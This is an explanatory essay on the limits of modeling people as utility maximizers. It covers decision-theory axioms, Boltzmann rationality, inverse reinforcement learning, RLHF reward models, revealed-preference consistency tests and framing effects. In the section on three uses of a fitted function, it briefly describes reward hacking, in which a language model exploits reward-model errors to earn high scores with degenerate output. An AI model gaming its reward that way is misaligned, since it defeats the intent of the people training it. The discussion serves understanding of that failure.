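# When modeling a human as a utility maximizer stops being a useful approximation

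## What it means to model a person as a utility maximizer

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists and machine-learning researchers often model a person as a utility maximizer, someone who chooses the available option with the highest number, perhaps with some random error. Economists use this model to forecast what people will buy and to judge whether a new tax leaves them better off. AI developers use it to turn human behavior, or human opinions of a system's output, into a score that the system can learn to raise. People depart from the model in systematic ways, so it is an approximation, and whether it is good enough depends on what it is used for.

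Economists say only that a person's preferences can be "represented as" maximizing utility. Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that this is because the numbers describe the preferences, and the person need not recognize them. Nor does the person need to do any calculation. A shopper who always takes tea over coffee, and coffee over water, behaves as if tea scored 3, coffee 2 and water 1. Scores of 100, 7 and 0 would do equally well. The substantive claim is that a single ranking lies behind all of the shopper's choices. It is false if the same shopper takes water over tea, because no assignment of numbers can fit all three choices.

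### The conditions on choice

Ranking by one number is possible only if a person's choices fit together in certain ways. Economists call these consistency conditions axioms.

Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that how demanding this is depends on what "prefers" means. If a preference is whatever someone picks, completeness holds automatically, since people who have to choose will choose something. If a preference is a judgment that one thing is better, people may not have one. The encyclopedia's example is comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

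Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defense of it is the "money pump". Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves them back at A with less money. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when preferences are complete and transitive.

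A utility function that records only the order of a person's preferences is not enough to rank gambles by their average utility, because averages also depend on the distances between the numbers. A coin flip between outcomes scored 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes scored 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second coin flip now ranks above the first.

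In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive those distances from preferences between gambles, using two more axioms. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People tend to balk at this when A is death and C is only ten pounds better than B. Stefánsson replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-pound note, despite the small risk of being killed. Independence means that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. Someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok should also prefer a coin flip between Cardiff and staying home to a coin flip between Bangkok and staying home.

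The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences between gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if some utility function exists for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to build the function with three holidays. Suppose you like Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and give them utilities of 0 and 1. If you are indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. If you had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4. You can choose any zero point and unit, as with temperature scales, and your preferences then determine the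 other utilities.

Two people's utilities therefore share no common scale, which matters whenever researchers pool the choices of many people. The same three numbers fit a traveler who would love to visit Cardiff and another who dislikes all the options but dislikes Cardiff least.

A further condition, invariance to description, is seldom listed because it is built into the notation. A utility function assigns numbers to options regardless of how they are worded, so "£100, with £5 off for cash" must get the same number as "£95, with £5 extra for cards". Stefánsson includes a narrow version of this condition, the reduction of compound lotteries, among the axioms. Under it, a prize of £5,000 for three heads in a row must be worth the same as a prize of £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since the chance of winning is one in eight both ways.

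Defenders of the axioms usually answer apparent violations by describing the options more finely. If the other items on the menu change how a person sees the tea, then "tea, with water also available" is a different option from plain tea, and the inconsistency disappears. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity this way. Sometimes this reply is right. Winning nothing after turning down a certain prize may be worse than just winning nothing, because of the disappointment. But a modeler who is free to split options without limit can fit any behavior and cannot predict the next choice, because it will always involve a new option.

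### Noise around a fixed utility

Hardly anyone chooses the same way every time. A strict maximizer would (ties aside), so a single contrary choice would sink the model. Economists deal with this by adding noise. In a random utility model, each option's utility gets a random bump up or down, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the bumps follow one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the chance of each choice takes a simple form, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive:

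P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / [exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B)) + exp(β·u(C)) + …]

Here u is the utility function, and the sum at the bottom runs over every available option. Machine-learning researchers call the assumption that people choose this way Boltzmann rationality. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes its range: at zero, choice is completely random, and as β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option. With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model:

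P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B)))]

Suppose someone choosing lunch at a canteen gets a utility of 2 from soup and 1 from a burger. With β at 1, the chance that they choose soup is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With β at 3, it is about 95%.

The 27 burger days can be read in two ways. In the economists' version, the diner made no mistake. Something only the diner could observe, perhaps a craving, made the burger preferable to the soup that day. Much of machine learning treats the burgers as mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, describes Boltzmann rationality as "a form of noisy optimality". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula for a person who settles for options that are, on average, close enough to the best. The two readings give identical forecasts, but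 a cook who wanted to please this diner would leave the menu alone on the first reading and serve soup every day on the second.

On either reading, the noise is random around a fixed utility. In the two-option formula, the diner is more likely to choose soup than the burger for any β above zero, so enough lunches will reveal the true ranking. A bias pushes choices in one direction, and more data does not remove it. A second diner likes soup better by the same margin but tends to take whatever comes first, and in this diner's canteen the burgers are at the front of the queue. The diner ends up with 73 burgers in a hundred lunches. Fitted to those lunches with β at 1, the Bradley–Terry model puts the burger one unit *above* the soup. A thousand lunches would give the same wrong answer with more precision. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if Boltzmann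 rationality cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behavior alone. No other method could recover the true ranking from the lunch records alone either, since behavior by itself cannot separate values from biases.

### From choices to rewards

Unlike choosing lunch, driving across a city takes hundreds of choices, each of which changes the options that come next. Researchers describe problems like this using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function is a utility function over situations and actions. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, with probabilities where its behavior varies. The learning system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards somewhat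 less weight.

In chess the reward function is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody knows quite how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would account for a person's observed behavior. Rawat and Rust credit the idea to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, though econometricians had worked on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

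To infer reward from behavior, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the two are related. Some algorithms assume that the person acts optimally, others that the person is Boltzmann-rational, and both assumptions treat the person as a maximizer. They also assume more than the canteen example did, because in a sequence of choices the value of an action combines its immediate reward with the expected value of everything that follows. Under the model, a driver who takes a slow road early on has looked ahead and judged it worthwhile. If the driver was just lost, the algorithm will wrongly infer a preference for slow roads.

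Jeon and colleagues extend the assumption well beyond demonstrations, treating nearly anything a person does around a robot as an approximately reward-maximizing choice from some set of options. A demonstration is a choice from all the ways the person could have done the task. A comparison is a choice between the two behaviors shown. Switching the robot off is a choice to stop it rather than let it continue, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do was bad. They note that when the person never sees an explicit list of options, the researcher has to guess the options, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

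Chatbot training relies on a reward model, a learned function that scores AI responses to predict human comparisons or ratings. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the standard method, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward model's scores in place of utilities, converts the gap between the two scores into the probability that the rater picks the first. Training then adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. This models the rater as a utility maximizer who has a fixed score for every possible response and, apart from some noise, picks the response with the higher score. Usually many raters supply the comparisons, and the method treats them as one such person.

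Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this score to train an AI system. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate a small set of good responses. They then collect comparisons between its outputs and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

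### Three jobs for one function

A fitted utility function has three different uses: predicting a person's choices, providing evidence of what they value, and giving an optimizer something to maximize.

A study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, uses a utility function both to predict what people will do and to represent what they value. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rates have varied little, so past data provide little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. The economists estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict what the same buyers would do under other rates. They also calculated whether Danes would be better off, which requires the further assumption that the estimated function measures what the buyers value. Anyone who only wants to forecast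 behavior under familiar conditions can skip utility and copy the pattern in the data. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning, and it does not require people to be rational.

Stefánsson reports a similar split between economists and philosophers. Economists have traditionally answered critics by saying that expected utility theory is only a device for representing and predicting choices, so it doesn't matter what goes on in people's minds. Several philosophers of economics have objected that this is too weak a basis for advice, because an adviser who recommends an option for having the highest expected utility needs utilities that exist before the choice and independently of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* makes the related point that someone could satisfy every axiom of a later theorem by Leonard Savage and still have preferences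 disconnected from their actual desires. The same note argues that when preferences satisfy the axioms, the best explanation is usually that they reflect what the person believes and wants. That seems a fair default, but it doesn't help with a diner who takes whatever is at the front of the queue.

The diner's fitted function, which puts burgers above soup, works well for prediction. It forecasts 73 burgers in a hundred lunches, so the kitchen orders the right number of buns. But the forecast fails if someone moves the burgers to the back. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that a wrong model can spoil both the estimated rewards and the predictions for changed conditions. As evidence of what the diner values, the function is wrong even when its forecasts are perfect, because the diner prefers soup. Using it as a target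 does more damage. An assistant that orders lunch to maximize the fitted utility will order a burger every day, so the diner also loses the 27 soups in a hundred they would otherwise have had.

Optimization can also be derailed by errors that barely affect predictive accuracy. Suppose a reward model scores a thousand possible responses correctly except for one bad response, which it ranks highest. The bad response would appear in only one of every five hundred random test pairs, so measured accuracy would barely change, but a search for the highest-scoring response would return it every time. Chatbot developers encounter this problem in practice and call it reward hacking. Rawat writes that without the penalty for drifting, the language model exploits inaccuracies in the reward model and earns high scores with degenerate behavior. The penalty limits how far the search can move from familiar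 responses, where raters' comparisons give the scores some support, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores.

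## Tests of how closely choices fit a utility function

Prediction, inference and optimization all start from the assumption that some utility function fits a person's choices at least roughly. Economists can test this without guessing what the function looks like. They give someone a sum of money and a list of prices, record what the person buys, then change the prices and repeat. Each purchase is informative because the buyer turned down everything else the money could have bought.

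### Afriat's theorem and the cost-efficiency index

Suppose a shopper has £12 to spend on fruit. In the first week, apples cost £2 a kilo and pears £1, and the shopper buys 5 kilos of apples and 2 of pears. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 2 kilos of apples and 5 of pears. The pear-heavy basket would have cost only £9 in the first week, leaving £3 for more fruit. If utility rises with more fruit, the first choice therefore implies that the apple-heavy basket has the higher utility. But the apple-heavy basket would also have cost £9 in the second week, so the second choice implies the opposite, and no such utility function fits both choices.

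A longer record can also contradict itself in a loop, in which the shopper buys A when B is affordable, B when C is affordable, and C when A is affordable with money to spare. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits some continuous utility function that always rises with more of any good if and only if the record has no such contradiction, either between two baskets or around a longer loop.

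Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a short proof that builds the utility function from the purchases. For example, a second shopper faces the same prices and spends £12 each week, buying 2 kilos of apples and 8 of pears in the first week, then 8 of apples and 2 of pears in the second. Each basket would have cost £18 at the other week's prices, so the two choices don't conflict. Every possible basket can be scored by what it would cost in the week when it is cheaper. Nothing that £12 could buy in either week scores above 12, and both of the shopper's baskets score exactly 12, so by this score the shopper bought the best available basket both times. With a longer record, the proof gives each purchase its own weight and starting point, then takes the lowest of the resulting scores.

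Afriat's theorem gives a yes-or-no test, and most people who make enough choices will contradict themselves somewhere. Afriat later proposed the critical cost-efficiency index to measure how serious the contradictions are. A basket counts as rejected only if it would have cost no more than some fraction *e* of what the person spent. At *e* = 1 this is the original test. As *e* falls, fewer baskets count as rejected and the contradictions disappear. The index is the largest *e* at which none remain. The first shopper's contradiction lasts as long as £9 is less than *e* × £12, so that shopper's index is 9/12, or 0.75. The second shopper's index is 1.

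### Budget experiments

*Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) used this index to test all the axioms of expected utility together. The subjects were 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA. In each of 50 rounds, each student divided a budget among three assets, whose prices changed from round to round. The students knew that exactly one asset would pay out and that all three were equally likely to do so. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the student for it.

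Just 16.1% of the students made choices that fit some utility function exactly. Most of the others came fairly close, and 63.1% had an index above 0.95.

Fitting *some* utility function is a weak requirement, though. Because the assets are equally likely to pay, 30 tokens on the first and 10 on the second is the same gamble as 10 on the first and 30 on the second. A student who buys more of the more expensive asset could therefore get the same gamble for less by swapping the amounts, and could spend the savings on a better one. The better gamble stochastically dominates the one the student bought, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance for some sums. Dembo and colleagues recalculated the index allowing only utility functions that respect stochastic dominance. Nobody fit one exactly. Only 28.0% scored above 0.95, and 16.1% did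 when the index allowed only expected utility.

These results count against expected utility, but they count almost as much against the theories that economists have proposed to replace it. Most of those theories grew out of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate independence. They weaken independence but keep expected utility's other assumptions. Rank-dependent utility, disappointment aversion and the later version of prospect theory all assume that people have complete and transitive preferences and respect stochastic dominance, so none of them can score higher than the best utility function that respects dominance. The average index for those functions was 0.875, against 0.852 for expected utility. Giving up independence could therefore raise the average by at most 0.023, which would leave the rival theories at least 0.125 short of a perfect score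 of 1. For 85.1% of the students, this remaining shortfall was larger than the possible gain from dropping independence, and for 65 of the 168 there was no possible gain.

Dropping the assumption of transitivity doesn't make the model fit the inconsistent students' choices either. Every student whose choices contained a contradiction had at least one like the fruit shopper's, choosing each of two baskets over the other. A person with intransitive preferences might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but would still have a definite preference between any two baskets.

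It is less clear how far this result extends beyond the experiment. All the odds were equal and nobody could lose money, so the experiment could reveal little about how people distort probabilities or react to losses. In an older experiment with unequal odds, but only 46 subjects, violations of independence were about as serious as the other violations. Dembo and colleagues also simulated students who chose at random but respected dominance as well as the real students did. The real students' choices were closer to expected utility, so their respect for dominance does not fully explain the fit.

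A good fit can also come from a rule of thumb. One student bought nearly equal amounts of all three assets in every round. Another put almost everything into whichever asset was cheapest. The first student's choices roughly fit expected utility for someone who cannot bear any risk, and the second's roughly fit it for someone indifferent to risk. But a student who split evenly to avoid thinking about the prices would make the same choices as one who was terrified of losing. Researchers cannot use the index to distinguish these two motives, which they need to do if they want to know how much risk a person should take on.

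### Does consistency carry over?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment of this kind and compared people's consistency scores with their finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The association remained when they controlled for factors related to people's circumstances, preferences and beliefs. They concluded that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that also matters outside the laboratory.

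If so, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts, with a coin flip deciding which account paid out. The researchers also had two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a customer's score in one did not predict their score in the other.

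A follow-up experiment suggests that the setting matters more than the subject of the choice. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes, all on the same kind of screen. This time, people who were more consistent in one task tended to be more consistent in the others, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. Consistency may therefore partly reflect skill at this kind of task, which is narrower than the general ability that Choi and colleagues had in mind. Either way, consistency is still correlated with wealth, though this doesn't show that it makes people richer.

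The supermarket score of 0.946 is weaker evidence of utility maximization than it looks. Chen and colleagues took each customer's splits between the two goods and shuffled them across that customer's budgets thousands of times. They counted someone as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records were more consistent than the real one. In the experiment, 77% of people passed, compared with 23% in the supermarket. So for most shoppers, the test could not distinguish two years of real purchases from the same purchases in a random order.

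Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the measurements. Shoppers don't have a set budget for meat and vegetables, so the researchers had to reconstruct one from monthly totals. Some of it reflects real changes in taste rather than mistakes. The customers wanted relatively more vegetables in spring, and their preferences also differed between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price goods.

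### Objections to the index

Researchers often describe an index of 0.8 as meaning that a person wastes 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, asks what this waste is measured against. It can't be the person's utility, since no utility function fits the choices. Waste could instead mean the money the person could have saved on the same goods, but the index doesn't always match that saving. In one of Echenique's examples, a consumer with an index of 0.8 could have saved 35% by buying each basket at the other's prices. The fruit shopper could have saved 25% this way, spending £18 instead of £24, but this matches their index of 0.75 only because the numbers are symmetric.

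Polisson and Quah defend a more careful reading. If the index is 0.8, there is some utility function under which the person never overpaid by more than about 20% for the utility they got, but under any utility function they overpaid by about that much on at least one purchase. Echenique recommends this wording. It is a much weaker claim than the usual one because it describes only the worst purchase, not all purchases together.

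This matters when researchers use the index to rank people. Echenique imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Most people would call Alice more consistent, yet both score 0.8, because the index depends on how severe the worst contradiction is, not on how often contradictions occur. Echenique also cites evidence that a single odd purchase often causes a low score.

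The index can also miss a contradiction entirely. Suppose the first shopper had bought 4 kilos of each fruit in the second week. That basket costs exactly £12 in both weeks, so the shopper could have bought it in the first week but chose 5 kilos of apples and 2 of pears instead. In the second week the shopper chose the 4-and-4 basket even though the earlier one cost only £9. These choices conflict, but the conflict disappears if the test counts only baskets that cost at least a penny less than £12, because that excludes the 4-and-4 basket from the first week's comparison. The index is therefore 1. Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, found that contradictions of this kind made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed.

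There is also no principled cutoff for a good score. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", since it resembles the usual standard of statistical significance. These objections apply less to the comparison between theories in Dembo and colleagues' experiment than they would to a ranking of people, because it compares scores for the same student on the same budgets. At every cutoff they report, at least three times as many students failed to respect dominance as respected it but failed expected utility. A different measure of error, based on how far each choice lies from an optimal one, gave similar results.

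### Inconsistent and unpredictable are different things

Someone whose choices fit no utility function may still be easy to predict. Suppose the first fruit shopper treats a high price as a sign of quality, and always buys 5 kilos of whichever fruit costs more and 2 kilos of the other. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the basket in any week when one fruit costs £2 and the other £1, even though the index is still 0.75.

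The second shopper, with a perfect index, is harder to forecast. Suppose that in the third week both fruits cost £1 a kilo. Any way of spending the £12 that includes some of each fruit would be consistent with the earlier purchases. Afriat's theorem guarantees that at least one utility function fits those purchases, but usually many do, and they predict different future choices, so forecasting requires further assumptions about the function's shape.

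Judging a forecast also requires some idea of how good a forecast could be. People differ, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so even the best model will make errors. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed measuring a model against both a crude baseline and the best forecast that anyone could make from the same information:

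completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

They applied this to 179 students in Zurich, who had stated what guaranteed payment they would find as good as each of 50 two-outcome gambles. The baseline forecast was the gamble's average payout. The best achievable forecast was the average answer that other students had given for the same gamble. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains, predicted almost as well.

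| Forecast | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout of the gamble | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer for each gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

Almost all of prospect theory's error of 67.38 comes from students giving different answers to the same question, so a better formula with the same inputs could hardly reduce it. A researcher would need to know more about each student to make much better predictions.

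The 11% for expected utility comes from a single utility curve, with one adjustable parameter, that Fudenberg and colleagues fitted to all the students. The best-fitting curve was almost a straight line, and a straight line just reproduces the baseline, which is the average payout. The result shows that one curve for everyone adds little, but a separate curve for each student might have done better. Dembo and colleagues report that in the three-asset experiment, where later researchers fitted each student separately, expected utility was 85.1% complete on average and its rivals 85.2%. The type of gamble matters too. The Zurich gambles included losses and a range of probabilities, which is where prospect theory differs most from expected utility.

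A theory can also score well just by being flexible. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a check in which researchers fit a theory to randomly generated answers. A theory that fits anything gets 0 for restrictiveness, and one that does no better than the baseline gets 1. Prospect theory got 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes. It would therefore have fit many patterns of answers that real people don't give, so its 95% score is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes accounting for flexibility in the measure itself, by scoring a theory on the whole range of forecasts it allows, not only the best one.

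### Thousands of gambles

Fifty gambles are too few to show what a very flexible model could do. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected a far larger set, now called choices13k, using workers on the website Mechanical Turk. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data to test language models, reports 14,711 participants and gives a sample question in which they choose between two machines. One machine pays $26 with a 95% chance and otherwise costs the player $1. The other pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. Participants received a tenth of whatever their chosen machine paid, or nothing if it lost money.

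Economists usually choose the form of the utility curve in advance, so when a theory predicts badly, it is hard to tell whether the theory or the curve is wrong. Peterson and colleagues instead had a neural network learn the curve from the data. In one version, the network learned a utility function but had to combine outcomes as expected utility theory requires. In another, it could also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. Liang reports that the prospect theory version predicted new choices slightly better than the expected utility version. It also predicted them better than prospect theory with the standard formulas.

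That is a small gain for prospect theory, given how badly expected utility did in Zurich. Much of expected utility's apparent failure may come from forcing its curve into a convenient shape. But learning the curve didn't close the whole gap. Citing this study, Liang lists choices between pairs of gambles among the problems where existing economic models perform far worse than machine learning. A network with no restrictions on how it uses the numbers finds regularities that the theories leave out.

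*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that searched for short formulas to predict people's choices on 8,931 problems from the choices13k dataset. The program rediscovered expected utility and, among its longer formulas, prospect theory, although it was given neither. The most accurate formula was longer still. It values outcomes and probabilities much as prospect theory does, but adds a step that compares the two gambles, focusing on the advantage each has over the other.

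Machine learning does not always need a huge dataset to outperform psychological theories. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a forecasting contest in which fairly generic machine-learning models did so after training on only 210 pairs of gambles. But machine learning does not always win, and economic models come close to the best achievable accuracy on several simpler problems, such as choices between investments with two or three equally likely outcomes. Liang notes that nobody yet knows what distinguishes the problems where the theories do well.

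Economic theories have an advantage when conditions change. Liang describes work by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues (2024), who trained models of risky choice on one set of data and tested them on another. The machine-learning models were more accurate within a data set, but the economic models generalized better across data sets when the new data involved different gambles. A utility function can be wrong in detail and still capture general patterns that apply to new choices, such as that people like money and mostly dislike risk. When forecasting the effects of a new tax or insurance plan, generalizing well may matter more than accuracy on familiar choices.

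### Prediction without a utility function

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues predict choices with a model much further from utility theory. They trained a language model on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments that covers many kinds of task besides gambling. The model predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's earlier choices. Its developers call it a foundation model of human cognition.

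Critics dispute the word "cognition". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people choose and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't if both give the same answers.

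These criticisms matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what people value, though little to someone who only wants to predict behavior in familiar tasks. Centaur would learn to predict a gambler's preference for a better prize the same way it would learn to predict that gambler's arithmetic mistakes, and its forecasts don't distinguish between the two.

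## Choices that change with the description

The budget experiments varied prices. Psychologists have tested a different requirement, invariance to description, by describing the same options in different words. They call it a framing effect when the change in wording changes people's choices.

### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read about the lives each program would save, and another read about the deaths.

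| Version | Certain program | Risky program | Chose the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance of 600 saved, 2/3 chance of none saved | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

Both versions describe the same two programs, one certain and one risky. For example, saving 200 of the 600 people with the certain program means that 400 die. Yet most students chose the certain program when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the risky one when they were described as deaths.

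Write u(n) for the utility of n people surviving. A student who takes the certain program in the lives-saved version must have

u(200) > 1/3·u(600) + 2/3·u(0)

and a student who takes the gamble in the deaths version must have

u(200) < 1/3·u(600) + 2/3·u(0)

A utility function can fit either answer, since people may be cautious or daring with lives, but no function can fit both.

Each student saw only one version, so the experiment cannot identify which students would have chosen differently in the other. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of the students (72% minus 22%) would have taken the certain program in one version and the gamble in the other. Random noise doesn't explain the gap, because in a random utility model a student has the same chance of choosing the certain program in both versions, so the two groups should choose it about equally often.

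The effect has held up in far larger samples, though it is smaller. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested the problem on 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect of 0.60 on Cohen's *d*, a standard scale for comparing effect sizes, against 1.13 in the original. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and it made little difference whether people answered in a laboratory or online, in the United States or abroad. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found an effect of 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023), an effect of 0.60 is about as large as the gap between 64% and 36%. That is a little over half the gap that Tversky and Kahneman found, but still far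 from the zero gap that a utility-maximizing model predicts.

### Prospect theory and its reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. In expected utility theory, people value outcomes. In prospect theory, they value gains and losses, measured from a reference point that they regard as neutral. A gamble that yields x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise no change is worth

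π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y)

The function v gives the value of a gain or loss. The function π converts probabilities into decision weights, which are too high for unlikely events and too low for moderately or very likely ones.

The curve of v flattens out in both directions. Winning $20 instead of $10 feels like a bigger improvement than winning $120 instead of $110, and the same goes for losses. The curve is also steeper for losses, so losing a sum generally hurts more than winning it pleases. Kühberger quotes a formula with typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

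v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses

Tversky and Kahneman estimated their value function from gambles for money, so applying it to lives can only illustrate the mechanism. In the lives-saved version, the natural reference point is that all 600 people die, and every survivor is a gain. Saving 200 people is then worth 200^0.88, or about 106, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain program has the higher value. In the deaths version, the natural reference point is that nobody dies. The certain loss of 400 people is worth about −439, and a 2/3 chance of losing 600 is worth about −418, so the gamble has the higher value. These calculations use the stated probabilities, but Tversky and Kahneman argue that decision weights favor the same choices.

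The reversal occurs because the curve flattens out and the wording changes the point from which people measure gains and losses. The factor of 2.25 doesn't contribute, because it multiplies the values of both programs in the deaths version.

Prospect theory can predict which way answers will shift if a forecaster knows how a question presents the outcomes, but it is much less help in working out what people value. A respondent who wants the certain program when outcomes are measured from 600 deaths wants the gamble when they are measured from none. A health ministry that wanted to follow the public's values would first have to pick a reference point, and prospect theory gives no reason to prefer one. Anyone who infers values from answers, including developers who collect ratings of AI responses, faces the same problem, because every question has to be worded somehow.

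Sometimes one description of a choice is plainly better than another. Tversky and Kahneman also gave 150 students two decisions on the same page. The students could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these students, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the two combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. An observer who knows that people prefer more money to less can tell that the first group's most common answer is the one to discard.

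No such fact settles the disease problem, and Tversky and Kahneman say it is "not obvious which preferences should be abandoned". They suggest that people facing a conflict like this ask how they will feel about the outcomes when they happen. But they also point out that the description can affect the feeling, since an amount may hurt less when it is described as a cost than as a loss. Their test is also hard to apply to the disease problem because the respondent is deciding for 600 strangers. A respondent may have no settled view about how much risk to take with other people's lives, in which case neither answer reveals such a view.

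### Whether the two versions mean the same thing

The case against the utility function depends on the two versions describing the same options. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, denies that most people read them that way. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that number. Someone who says they have £10 for the taxi isn't lying if they have £12. On this reading, the certain program might save more than 200 people when the description is "200 people will be saved", and fewer when it is "400 people will die". It would then be sensible to choose the certain program in the first version and the gamble in the second.

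Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone. Of the respondents, 64% said they had read the number in the certain option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among the "at least" readers. In another condition, the certain option mentioned both the 200 people who would live and the 400 who would not, and the share of "at least" readers fell to 24%. When the problem described both options in full, the wording no longer affected choices. However, people reported their reading after choosing, so some may have settled on the reading that made their choice look sensible.

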